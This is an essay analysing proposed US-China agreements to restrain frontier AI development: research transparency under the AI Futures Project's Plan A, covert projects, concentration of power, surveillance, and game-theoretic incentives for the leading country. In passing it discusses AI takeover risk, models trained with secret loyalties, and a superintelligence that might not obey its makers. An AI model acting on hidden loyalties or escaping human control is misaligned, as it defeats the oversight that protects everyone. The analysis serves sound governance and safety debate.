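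Cotra thinks openness would make enforcement simpler too. Regulators wouldn't need to foresee every loophole, because researchers at competing companies could see when someone broke the spirit of a rule and complain immediately. A company that cheated would find it hard to predict how thousands of strangers might analyse its logs. Companies and governments would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model.

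The group also expects openness to make risky research less rewarding. For instance, many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning traces, but a company might develop a model with unreadable reasoning because it fears a competitor will do it first. With public research, the company could see that nobody else was trying. If it went ahead anyway, its competitors would immediately get the same advantage.

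This probably overstates how much publication would slow research. A company that discovers a method can still be the first to use it, and many researchers like to publish. Readers raised both points under the AI Futures Project's announcement, and one reader reported that a co-author of the plan had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Openness can also speed up a field, as it did when Google published the transformer and other companies built their businesses on it. The AI Futures Project replies that it would welcome lower spending on algorithms, because it would rather have AI improve through more computing power, which governments can control more easily.

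Openness could also discourage some safety research, because under total transparency a company that found embarrassing behaviour in its models couldn't keep the result quiet. The group admits that companies might respond with "safety theater", choosing research that makes them look good.

### Could a covert project keep up?

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. But the covert project could read everything the open projects published while keeping its own work secret.

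The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with the same algorithms would still have far too little computing power. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research. A covert Chinese project has about 500,000, or half a percent of the number used for research. It would have to train much smaller models and run far fewer experiments.

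It wouldn't get identical methods either, because some improvements are hard to copy from a publication. The group makes rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

- **Total research transparency: 67%.** Most of the rest consists of large datasets.
- **Filtered transparency: 47%.** Researchers work inside a guarded boundary, and auditors send out edited reports. Researchers can go home, and take what they remember with them.
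- **Algorithmic security: 14%.** Researchers and auditors live on the site and can't leave or communicate with anyone outside.

The group says it has no expertise in security and would welcome better estimates. But the differences between its estimates could matter a lot. Suppose the open projects made training 100 times as efficient over the life of the deal, and the percentages apply to the logarithm of that gain. Without doing any research of its own, a covert project would get a 22-fold improvement under total transparency, compared with about ninefold under filtered transparency and twofold under algorithmic security.

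Kokotajlo's claim therefore seems right as long as the open projects keep improving. It is weaker once they pause, as they would under Plan A in the mid-2030s. By the catch-up formula, a project with half a percent of the computing would catch up with a paused leader in about 3 years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or 29 years if it improved 1.2-fold. To keep the project from catching up for a decade, governments would have to hold efficiency gains below about 1.7-fold a year. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that algorithms can't be safely published under Plan A unless their development is also slowed.

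The plan does try to slow them by having governments steer companies towards bigger training runs and towards methods that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or code written for particular hardware. But the group thinks alignment research will probably produce some better algorithms as a side effect, and a covert project could use those as soon as they appeared.

The plan's timetable also has a smaller safety margin than it first appears. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement calculated that the covert project in the scenario would reach superintelligence in about 2044, four years after the open projects. But Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and a longer pause would give the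 covert project the four extra years it needs, or more.

The group says that by 2040 it would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to better monitoring and lie detectors. It thinks inspectors would probably find a project of that size even without them, but it is less sure. The plan therefore depends on a technology that doesn't yet work reliably. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the modelling of covert projects as the group's current best guess.

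That paper also discusses a version of the plan that would limit AI mainly by limiting chips. Governments could enforce it more easily, and if the deal collapsed there would be fewer idle chips to restart the race with. But the covert project's 500,000 chips would be a larger share of the world's total, so the open projects' advantage in computing power would protect them less.

### Who would decide what to do?

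Even if everyone can see a dangerous method, someone still has to stop its use. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. This worries American regulators because they can't test in advance what such a model will learn, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president and Xi argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

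*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that this leaves out the most important part of the agreement, which is how the countries would decide what to allow. Governments usually sign agreements to settle disputes by rules instead of by relative strength, as members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to do. Plan A covers in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions together. The critic doubts the omission is accidental, because any voting rule that suited one superpower would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

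Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal. He thinks transparency and mutual deterrence would be an improvement even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. That may be true once a deal exists, but the critic answered that governments would be reluctant to sign one without a procedure for handling disputes. They would be exposing their economies to a rival without knowing what might provoke an attack. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the sign of dangerous AI progress might be that a panel of experts known for disagreeing with each other had agreed that it was or might be happening.

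Another sceptic, commenting under the announcement, imagined a more ordinary failure. An Indian company publishes a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce, and its model seems to have become cleverer. American regulators have 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time they raise the matter with India, several companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a model that has done no visible harm. The sceptic doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

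These criticisms are persuasive, and the plan's own list of possible failures includes similar problems. In several of those failures, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or approve a safety case because they want it to be true. Publication makes such mistakes easier to notice. Courts and journalists could use the published evidence to challenge an official, but they would have much less influence over a foreign government.

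Another concern in the critique is that the equipment for monitoring data centres could expose what people ask their AI systems. Plan A would keep customers' conversations separate from public research records, and let some models run without storing conversations at all. But it would reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for this full privacy, and only for models behind the frontier. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Publishing research doesn't require anyone to read customers' messages, so governments could accept publication without allowing access to those messages.

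### If the secrets have already leaked

Companies would lose much less by publishing their secrets if rivals were already stealing them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says American frontier research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and that the leading laboratories have probably been penetrated. If that is right, American companies are giving up outside scrutiny to keep their methods secret, while China gets many of those methods anyway.

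Companies would find it very hard to stop a determined state from stealing their algorithms. SL5 is security specialists' label for protection that can withstand the most capable governments, and the AI Futures Project considers it incredibly difficult to achieve for algorithms. The strictest arrangement it describes would confine researchers to a campus, which few good researchers would accept, and the project still expects 14% of progress to leak.

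But evidence that companies are vulnerable doesn't show how much a rival has taken. Scher's estimate that public methods may be several months behind the frontier suggests that companies still keep some methods secret, at least from the public. A spy may also steal a file without learning which of its ideas worked, or may get it months late. Publication would give rivals the methods promptly, along with the code and the record of failed experiments.

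Weak security is also a much stronger argument for sharing between the United States and China than for sharing with everyone. Both countries have large intelligence services that could already steal a good deal, so publication would help them far less than it would help a small company or a terrorist group. In an exchange between the two countries, the United States would at least see Chinese methods in return.

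### Three degrees of sharing

Rivals could share much less than Plan A proposes. They might exchange only safety findings, such as test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour. Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to do something close to this. Alternatively, rivals might show each other all their research without publishing it.

| | Safety findings only | All research between the parties | Full publication |
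|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Secret methods still reward whoever has them | The parties lose most of their advantage over each other but keep it over outsiders | Companies compete on chips, data and customers more than on methods |
| Safety research | Known problems spread, but a rival can't check how a model was trained | Experts chosen by the parties can check the whole safety case | Anyone can check it and run new experiments |
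| Spread to third parties | Small, unless a finding also makes AI more capable | Considerable, because people remember methods | Nearly complete for methods that are easy to copy |
| Covert project run by a party | Gains little | Can use almost everything | Can use almost everything, plus work by outsiders |

Sharing safety findings is the easiest place to start, and it could prevent some accidents. But it does little to help decide whether to approve very capable systems, because the evidence about those systems' goals lies in their training.

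Sharing all research between the parties would solve much of that problem, since American and Chinese evaluators could read each other's safety cases. It would also keep some methods from third parties for a while. But the covert projects with the most chips would probably belong to the American or Chinese government, which would already have the methods. Keeping the research secret from everyone else would therefore not hinder the most dangerous kind of cheating, and it would exclude the independent researchers whose criticism the AI Futures Project values most.

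Publishing algorithms in full helps safety research the most, but it also most helps third parties, including people with no interest in safety. One commenter on Plan A fears that third parties could use new techniques to build much more dangerous versions of models that anyone can already download.

Full publication also fits badly with the plan's principle of reversibility. If the deal collapsed, destroying the new data centres would roughly restore the old balance of computing power, but the rivals and dozens of other developers would still have every algorithm published in the meantime. It seems wiser to share in stages, beginning with safety findings and moving to an exchange between the parties if inspections go well. They could publish later if secrecy was damaging oversight.

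### Why the leader pays most

The country with the better methods gives more than it receives in any exchange. If American methods are three times as efficient as Chinese ones, China can get three times as much out of its chips by adopting them, while the United States gains only the methods that China has found and it has not. The American companies would also lose some of their most valuable intellectual property. The AI Futures Project expects both the companies and much of the US executive branch to object.

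Sharing algorithms alone wouldn't make the two countries equal, because the United States would still have far more chips. But Cotra points out that Plan A also limits competition over computing power, which would probably shrink that advantage too. She would welcome total transparency but calls it "a very tall order", and expects the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

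Kokotajlo says China's progress largely depends on copying American progress, so slowing American research would slow Chinese research too. If so, the United States could lose less by sharing its algorithms if it made fewer new discoveries, which Plan A is designed to bring about. It would still have to hand over its existing methods, which would be most valuable to China at the start of the deal, when neither side had much experience of the other keeping its word.

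A country that is behind could agree to share algorithms even if it thought the danger of AI was exaggerated, because it would gain better methods while giving up little in return. The leading country would need to believe that the danger was serious, or that its secrets were about to leak anyway. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%.

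## Does enforcing restraint concentrate power?

Rivals that shared all their algorithms would have less reason to run separate AI projects. They might merge the projects to save money and end suspicion, and whoever ran the merged project would control the most capable AI in the world. Dangerous concentrations of power like this one are Carlsmith's biggest worry about how restraint could do more harm than good.

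Some kinds of restraint carry little risk of concentrating power; a company that drops out of the race, for example, gains no power over anyone. Racing ahead in order to slow down later is riskier, because the company first has to get well ahead of everyone else. The danger is greatest when rivals have to hold each other to a limit. They might merge their projects, a military power might impose the limit on everyone else, or governments might start watching large numbers of people to find secret research.

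### Regulators that don't build

Ordinary regulation mostly avoids concentrating power in this way, because bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration don't make the products they approve. Their officials can delay a product or favour a company, but they don't gain a monopoly on the product. Carlsmith accepts that the power to say "stop" and "go" may be worrying in itself, but points out that governments already have it over other technologies.

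Dario Amodei has proposed a system like this for AI. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside testers would check models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power strictly to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism, because a government that could block a model for any reason could also demand that the model praise the president.

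Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *2023*, a 2026 essay about how he formed his views, that aligning a model means choosing its values. He considers that choice a form of expression protected by the First Amendment, and says the government must not decide what counts as alignment. Government tests of whether a model will help make a biological weapon seem compatible with this view. Tests for loss of control are harder to reconcile with it, because officials would have to say which goals a model may have.

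### One project for everyone

Ball makes a separate argument that a ban on superintelligence leads to a monopoly. He put it to Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. They were discussing the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Ball's reasoning goes like this:

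1. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it. Researchers have to build it, or large parts of it, and test it under tight controls.
2. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do that.
3. The group would then have a monopoly, and might become a "global governmental cartel".

The argument applies only to a ban that is meant to end. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and none of them has needed an official cloning project. Ball seems to accept this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him saying he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". Ball objected to the promise to lift the ban once somebody had shown that superintelligence was safe. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. He also complains that Ball and Sriram Krishnan,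 a White House adviser who endorsed Ball's view, offer only two choices: building superintelligence as soon as possible or handing unchecked power to a global organisation.

Carlsmith replies to Ball that aircraft and drug makers also have to build and test things to learn whether they are safe, and regulators have never had to merge them into one company. A law could let several AI companies run supervised experiments in the same way. Tegmark argues for a similar system, in which companies would bring their evidence to independent experts. Ball answers him that aviation officials check whether a plane's parts meet detailed technical standards, such as those for the chemistry of a turbine blade, and don't ask for proof that the plane won't crash. AI has few such standards, so it would be harder to regulate than aircraft, but this is no reason to have only one developer.

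Carlsmith concedes that the reply works much less well between rival states. The United States and China have no neutral regulator that both would trust with their training methods. If they want to approve stronger systems together, one solution is a joint project in which neither keeps secrets from the other. So Ball is wrong about restraint in general, but the danger he describes is real for treaties that let AI advance.

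The risk of concentrating power depends heavily on the agreement's design. MIRI's draft treaty stops frontier development, so there is no approved project for anyone to capture. Plan A keeps separate companies in both the United States and China. The two countries could also each judge their own systems and let the other check the process. This would keep two projects, but each country would have weaker evidence about the other's systems.

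Some opponents of a single project worry very little about monopoly. MIRI (2025) says that if one project operated under tight international control and all other frontier development were banned, "by far the likeliest outcome" would be that everyone dies. Putting the researchers in one organisation would end the race between them, but they still wouldn't know how to control what they built.

### What joint projects have looked like

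The host country of a joint AI project could use what the project builds against the other members, who would have given up their own projects to join. People who favour a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. CERN's member states govern it together, its founding convention rules out military work, and it publishes its results. An AI project would carry more risk for its members than CERN does, because a particle collider can't be used to conquer a neighbour and physicists elsewhere are free to build their own.

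Britain experienced this after it merged its work on the atomic bomb into the much larger American project in 1943. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also made nuclear knowledge secret by default, cut off most of the exchange between the two countries. The United States had the factories and most of the staff, so Britain could do little but protest. It had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

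The United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union could not have vetoed punishments for breaking the rules. The Soviets had good reason to suspect that the authority would mostly serve the United States.

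A joint AI project could try to avoid both problems by running its models only on sites that several members guard, and only with permission from each of them. No host could then take a working system for itself. But any of these members could also block safety experiments or emergency work to catch a covert project. A government that expected this might prefer to keep running its own laboratory in secret.

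### Limits imposed by force

A state or coalition with overwhelming military strength could skip negotiations, forbid others to develop advanced AI, and attack those who tried. Carlsmith notes that this avoids much of the difficulty over secrets, since the strongest power doesn't have to show its safety cases to anyone. But it would concentrate power more than a negotiated agreement would.

The enforcer would have to remain stronger than everyone it was restraining. If its strength came from AI, it would probably keep developing the technology it denied to others, and no outsider would be able to stop it if its own systems became dangerous. Carlsmith counts this among his central concerns about restraint, even when the enforcer is a coalition of democracies, as some strategists propose. *The perpetual technological cage*, a post by a supporter of the ban on superintelligence, raises the same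 fear on behalf of everyone outside the two leading countries, warning that whoever builds superintelligence first will make sure nobody can follow. One reader objected that a superintelligence might not take orders from any country. That may be true, but much weaker AI could still give an obedient army a decisive advantage.

The danger of concentrating power also depends on a treaty's design, which can reduce it but not remove it. In MIRI's draft, the limits would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else, so neither would get stronger AI by enforcing them. But the two would still run the Executive Council and could approve attacks on projects in countries that had never signed. This might look a lot like rule by two superpowers to those countries.

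Nuclear weapons show how long such an arrangement can last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have their weapons. Other members have to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five open only the civilian sites they choose to offer for inspection. The treaty has probably made the world safer, but it has also preserved the advantage of the countries that built nuclear weapons first.

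### Watching the researchers

Inspectors looking for chips can mostly watch buildings, but those looking for forbidden research would have to monitor people, including who has changed jobs, what code researchers are writing and whom they talk to. A security service could use the same information to find a journalist's sources or break up an opposition party. Carlsmith considers the surveillance needed to detect such research with high confidence much scarier than anything required for chips, even if AI did the monitoring in a way that protected privacy.

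An international agreement could make this worse by requiring governments to conduct surveillance. A government that wanted to read its scientists' messages could say that its rival insisted on it, and this might well be true.

Powers created for one purpose also tend to be used for others. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, let American investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism. The National Security Agency relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of people with no connection to terrorism, and the public found out only through a leak in 2013.

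How much surveillance a treaty needs depends on how sure the parties want to be that no one is cheating. If they accept some secret research and rely on chip inspections to stop anyone from using it at scale, they could limit close monitoring to the leading companies, which have about 5,000 technical staff. To be nearly certain, they would have to monitor tens of thousands of researchers and anyone who owned a few good chips. Careful design can't remove this problem, because the limits would have to cover smaller and smaller machines as algorithms improved.

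| Design | Who would control the most capable AI | Who would enforce the limits | Surveillance of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Whoever already has it, under monitoring | The United States and China, each with a veto | Extensive, because the treaty bans research |
| Plan A | Several companies in both countries, with public access | The two governments, each able to destroy the other's new data centres | Almost total on research campuses, less outside |
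| Single joint project | Whoever runs the project | Its members | Extensive outside the project |
| Limits imposed by one coalition | The coalition | The coalition | Mostly espionage, with little cooperation |

### What an unrestrained race would do

These dangers have to be compared with what would happen without enforcement, and the present distribution of power is a poor guide to that. A handful of companies are building frontier AI. If one of them, or the government that controls it, reaches superintelligence well ahead of the rest and can control the technology, its leaders may have more power than any treaty body would.

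*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a version of this in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences. Today, employers need workers, who can strike, and rulers need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Many coups have failed because too few people went along with them. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove much of their power to refuse. It would also leave fewer employees inside an AI company who might notice their boss planning a power grab and report it.

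Ball shares some of these fears. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies become worth $50 trillion. In the debate with Tegmark, he described his nightmare as a "rentier state", where a few people who control a vital asset rule without real democratic legitimacy. Below them are a middle class with legal protections and, lower still, a large underclass with very little say over their own lives. Ball thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this much more likely. But his description would fit the winner of an unregulated race at least as well.

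He can still reasonably oppose a ban, because he thinks it would prevent so little. Asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, he said 0.01%, then wrote later that he had made up the number on the spot and considered the whole concept unserious. Someone who puts the danger that low will see restraint as a risk of tyranny with almost nothing to set against it. Tegmark puts the chance above 90% without regulation, so he would accept a good deal of political risk to bring it down. (Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. That gives him an interest in the outcome, though he made the argument before the announcement.)

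Fear of concentrated power can also be a reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith points out that a government unconvinced by the risk of losing control of AI might still join to prevent a rival from trying to gain military supremacy, or to avoid a war over it. This reason would appeal most to the countries that expect to lose the AI race, as nearly all do.

Restraint would probably also shift influence from companies to governments, and perhaps to armies in particular, a point Carlsmith takes from Bostrom. Many people would welcome this, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. However, governments already have police and soldiers, and some of them don't hold free elections.

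### Does delay help?

Advocates of restraint often say that a pause would give societies time to prepare. Laws would need to settle who may command military AI, and courts and legislatures would need the means to enforce them. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that better laws alone could not control an executive branch that had superintelligence. Legislators and judges would need AI of their own to keep up with what the executive was doing. Setting that up would take years, and a fast race may not leave enough time.

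But time helps politics less reliably than it helps safety research. A second year of research usually builds on the first, while Carlsmith warns that the balance of power can get worse during a pause, and that it's harder to say when a society is "ready" than when a technical problem is solved. A ten-year pause would outlast at least two American presidential terms, and a single bad leader could turn the monitoring system on critics. Limits on training could also entrench the companies that are already ahead. MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models above its training cap while stopping newcomers from building anything similar, although anyone can download some of those existing models for free.

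Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of delay cuts the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 18%, but enforcing it raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The net gain is one point, more than the 0.75 points needed, on Carlsmith's figures, to justify the delay for people now alive. If the chance of dictatorship rose by 1.5 points instead, the net gain would be half a point, too little for people now alive but still well above the 0.1 points needed for civilisation as a whole. If the year were used to build good checks, the chance of dictatorship might fall, and both effects would then favour waiting.

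The level at which AI development stops also matters. Plan A would pause once AI roughly matched the best human minds. By then AI could probably do the work of most officials and much of the police, so the checks would have to exist before the pause began. MIRI's blunter draft treaty would halt development earlier, which looks safer in this respect at least, because rulers would depend more on human cooperation while legislators worked on the problem.

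### Safeguards and what they cost

Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses (dates on which powers expire unless renewed). These measures, along with narrow powers and monitoring that protects privacy, would make abuse harder, but most of them would also make it easier to cheat on the limits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but it has no army and makes no weapons. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides on punishment. This division of authority makes the agency very unlikely to become a dictatorship, but it also slows enforcement. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and again in 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would need faster enforcement, because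 a hidden cluster might pass the training cap in days. It could let one body order a short emergency stop, much as MIRI's draft does for research, and require several bodies to agree before anyone used force or approved a stronger system.

**Sunset clauses.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Parts of the Patriot Act also had expiry dates, but Congress kept renewing them while the public knew nothing about the collection of phone records. An expiry date is only useful if the people voting on renewal know how officials have used the power. It can also undermine an agreement. Key limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, and Trump gave this as one of his reasons for leaving the deal in 2018. If limits on AI had a known end date, each side would know when to have its chips and algorithms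 ready. It would make more sense for the surveillance powers used to enforce the limits to expire before the limits on training do, though inspectors would then be less able to find secret research in the later years, when better algorithms had made it more dangerous.

Inspectors with narrow powers can miss violations. Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mainly checked material that countries had declared. Iraq took advantage of this to run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors were visiting. In 1997, governments agreed on an additional protocol with wider access, but each country can choose whether to accept it. AI inspectors with a short list of forbidden methods would similarly miss anything not on it, including a new kind of AI. The vague wording in MIRI's draft would catch more, but would also let officials stretch the ban to cover people they disliked.

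Automated code review protects secrets better than it protects freedom, because whoever controls the reviewing system decides what it looks for. A government could use it to search for political dissent instead of training methods. The parties could publish a hash of the approved software so that outsiders could check that nobody had changed it, but a state could still run a second system. Nuclear inspections allow "managed access", in which a country can cover sensitive equipment before inspectors enter a room, but inspectors can still take swabs and find traces of uranium. If a company hid part of its code, inspectors would have no physical traces to test.

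An agreement meant to last a few years could omit the most dangerous of these powers. It could keep AI projects separate, focus on chips, and monitor researchers only at declared companies. A government could probably hide a small research team for a while, and its rival would have to accept that risk when signing.

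## Would the leading country lose its lead by agreeing?

A government deciding whether to sign has to compare what it gains if both sides hold back with what it loses if only one does. Carlsmith illustrates the choice with a hypothetical in which two countries could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and if people survive, your country shapes the future. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the rival shapes the future if people survive. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the future falls somewhere between the two countries' preferences.

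You also have to decide how good each outcome would be. For illustration, we use invented values of 1 for a world that your country shapes, 0.6 for the mixed world, 0.2 for the rival's world and 0 for extinction. We also assume that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival shows what each choice is worth to you.

| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
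|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 plus half of 0.08 = 0.29 |

If the rival holds back, you do slightly better by holding back too, even without a treaty, because winning isn't worth an extra 40% chance of extinction. But if the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only by working together. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to go for a hare.

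In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Carlsmith's example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the mixed world is worth less than about 0.56. At 0.5, for instance, holding back together is worth only 0.45, so both countries rush and get 0.29 each. They would then need inspections and penalties to make holding back worthwhile.

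The example is close to that line, and it assumes the danger is very high. With the same values, you would hold back only if you thought rushing alone carried at least a 46% chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. At 25%, rushing alone would be worth 0.75, so even an agreement that removed the danger completely would be better only if it led to a world worth more than 0.75 to you. Someone who cares little about which country comes out ahead might easily value the mixed world that highly, but national leaders may not.

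Carlsmith argues that people shouldn't assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt, a government that treats its rival's cheating as inevitable can help cause it. He doesn't claim that the real incentives favour slowing down.

### How sure you would have to be

With the original values, holding back is the better choice only if you are at least 84% sure that the rival will do the same. You gain 0.04 if you both hold back, but lose 0.21 if only you do.

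The leading country needs more assurance than the follower. A leader with an 80% chance of winning a race has to be 89% sure that its rival will comply, while a follower with a 20% chance has to be only 68% sure. The value of the shared outcome matters much more than the odds of winning. If this mixed world were worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, two evenly matched countries would each need to be only 49% sure.

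These figures rest on the assumption that the decision is final, which makes holding back look riskier than it is. A country that caught its rival breaking the agreement could resume development, and a country with a lead has some time to notice the cheating.

Racing could also be worse than the table shows. Carlsmith points out that each country's project might add its own danger. If both countries built superintelligence and the risks from the two projects were independent, the chance of survival would be only 20% (0.5 × 0.4). Racing would then be worth about 0.12, assuming a mixed world afterwards, slightly more than the 0.08 from letting the rival go ahead alone. A 50% chance that the rival would hold back would be enough to justify holding back too.

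### When one side doubts the danger

Some governments may not believe in the danger. For them, rushing while their rival holds back is worth 1 and both holding back is worth 0.6, so they would rush even if they trusted their rival completely. Carlsmith warns that such a government might not even want everyone to slow down, which makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

A doubter's choice depends on its position in the race. With even odds of winning, the race is worth 0.6 to it, the same as the agreement. A doubter that is ahead has better odds than that, so it would refuse to sign. One that is behind would have good reason to sign and then cheat, since the agreement would slow the leader while the doubter caught up in secret.

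Better inspections would help with a country that cheats, but they can't get the leading country to sign if it doubts that AI is dangerous. It would have to see stronger evidence of the danger, or want an agreement for another reason, such as preventing a war.

### A secret race in algorithms

Even two governments that take the danger seriously might race in secret to improve their algorithms. Building superintelligence could kill its builders, but a better training method doesn't pose that danger while limits on chips stop anyone from using it at scale. The method would also be useful if the rival broke the agreement. A government could therefore want to do the research whatever its rival did, which would make the research a prisoner's dilemma even if building superintelligence is a stag hunt.

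If inspectors can't check research, each government will expect the other to continue it. Carlsmith thinks this could happen even if both were convinced that AI might cause extinction, as long as each thought its own project was less dangerous or badly wanted to be the one in charge.

The secret race would limit how long an agreement on chips could last, because better algorithms would gradually make hidden chips more dangerous. It might also end the agreement before hidden chips became too dangerous, because governments could start preparing for a collapse in advance. A government that expects the agreement to collapse in its fourth year has a reason to prepare to leave in the third, and a rival that foresees this may prepare in the second. Carlsmith fears that countries would trust each other less, leave early or never sign. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the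 risk of a covert project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

This is a good reason to doubt that an agreement could last for decades, but a weaker reason to refuse one lasting a few years, because without an agreement the same race would continue with far more researchers and chips. Governments could also weaken the incentive to cheat by agreeing in advance to tighten computing limits at fixed dates, so that a secret discovery would be worth less by the time anyone could use it.

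### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Other estimates come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute, whose figures appear in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The AI Futures Project estimates the overall lead.

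| Estimate | What it measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average Chinese lag since 2023 on many combined tests | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier in April 2026 | about 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, from NDTV | How far leading Chinese open models trailed in mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| AI Futures Project | The American lead in August 2026 | 4 to 8 |
| Scher and colleagues | How long China would take to catch up if only the United States paused (2025) | about 6 |
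| AI Futures Project | The same, if the United States halted in 2026 | about 12 |

The gap looks fairly consistent, but sources disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. The British figure was six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to be shrinking, though UK AISI measured only skill at cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the American agency thinks the gap is growing, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it staying roughly constant. The Decoder suspects the agency has a political agenda, but the agency also ran private tests, in which DeepSeek's model performed worse than its developer had reported.

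Some widely quoted figures don't measure how many months one country is ahead of another. Epoch AI also reports that the best open models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this isn't a comparison of countries. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% gap in scores from Stanford University's AI Index, but a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

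Individual releases can make the race look closer than it is. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire calls it probably the most capable Chinese model. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month, but it had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test of hacking skill, the leading American models completed full exploits, which give an attacker control of a system, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 completed none.

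The tests compare models that companies have released, so they can't show how far ahead either country is with unreleased models. They also leave out the United States' much larger supply of chips. A six-month lead is not very long if AI keeps improving at a steady rate, but it could be decisive if AI starts to do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

### How an agreement could cost the leader its lead

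The simplest way for a country to lose its lead is to regulate at home while its rivals do not. NDTV reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued after Kimi K3 appeared that the United States could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies could slow down for a while and speed up again if China were about to overtake them. China might also follow the American example. But if it didn't, the United States would have to notice China catching up in time to respond, and the smallest gap Epoch AI found was only four months.

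An agreement that binds both countries can still give the follower time to catch up. Under a common ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop first, and the follower can continue until it reaches the same level. At the present gap, that might take less than a year without any cheating. Carlsmith points out that an agreement could in principle hold every country at its current level instead. MIRI's draft comes fairly close to this by banning large new training runs for everyone, but Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks.

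The United States might keep its advantage in chips under a common ceiling if the agreement also fixed each country's share of computing power. Otherwise, China could use the time to build up its own chip industry.

If approving new systems required the leading country to share secrets, that loss would be the hardest to reverse. A leader worried about its position would therefore prefer an agreement that fixed each country's share of computing power and required little exchange of methods, at least in the early years.

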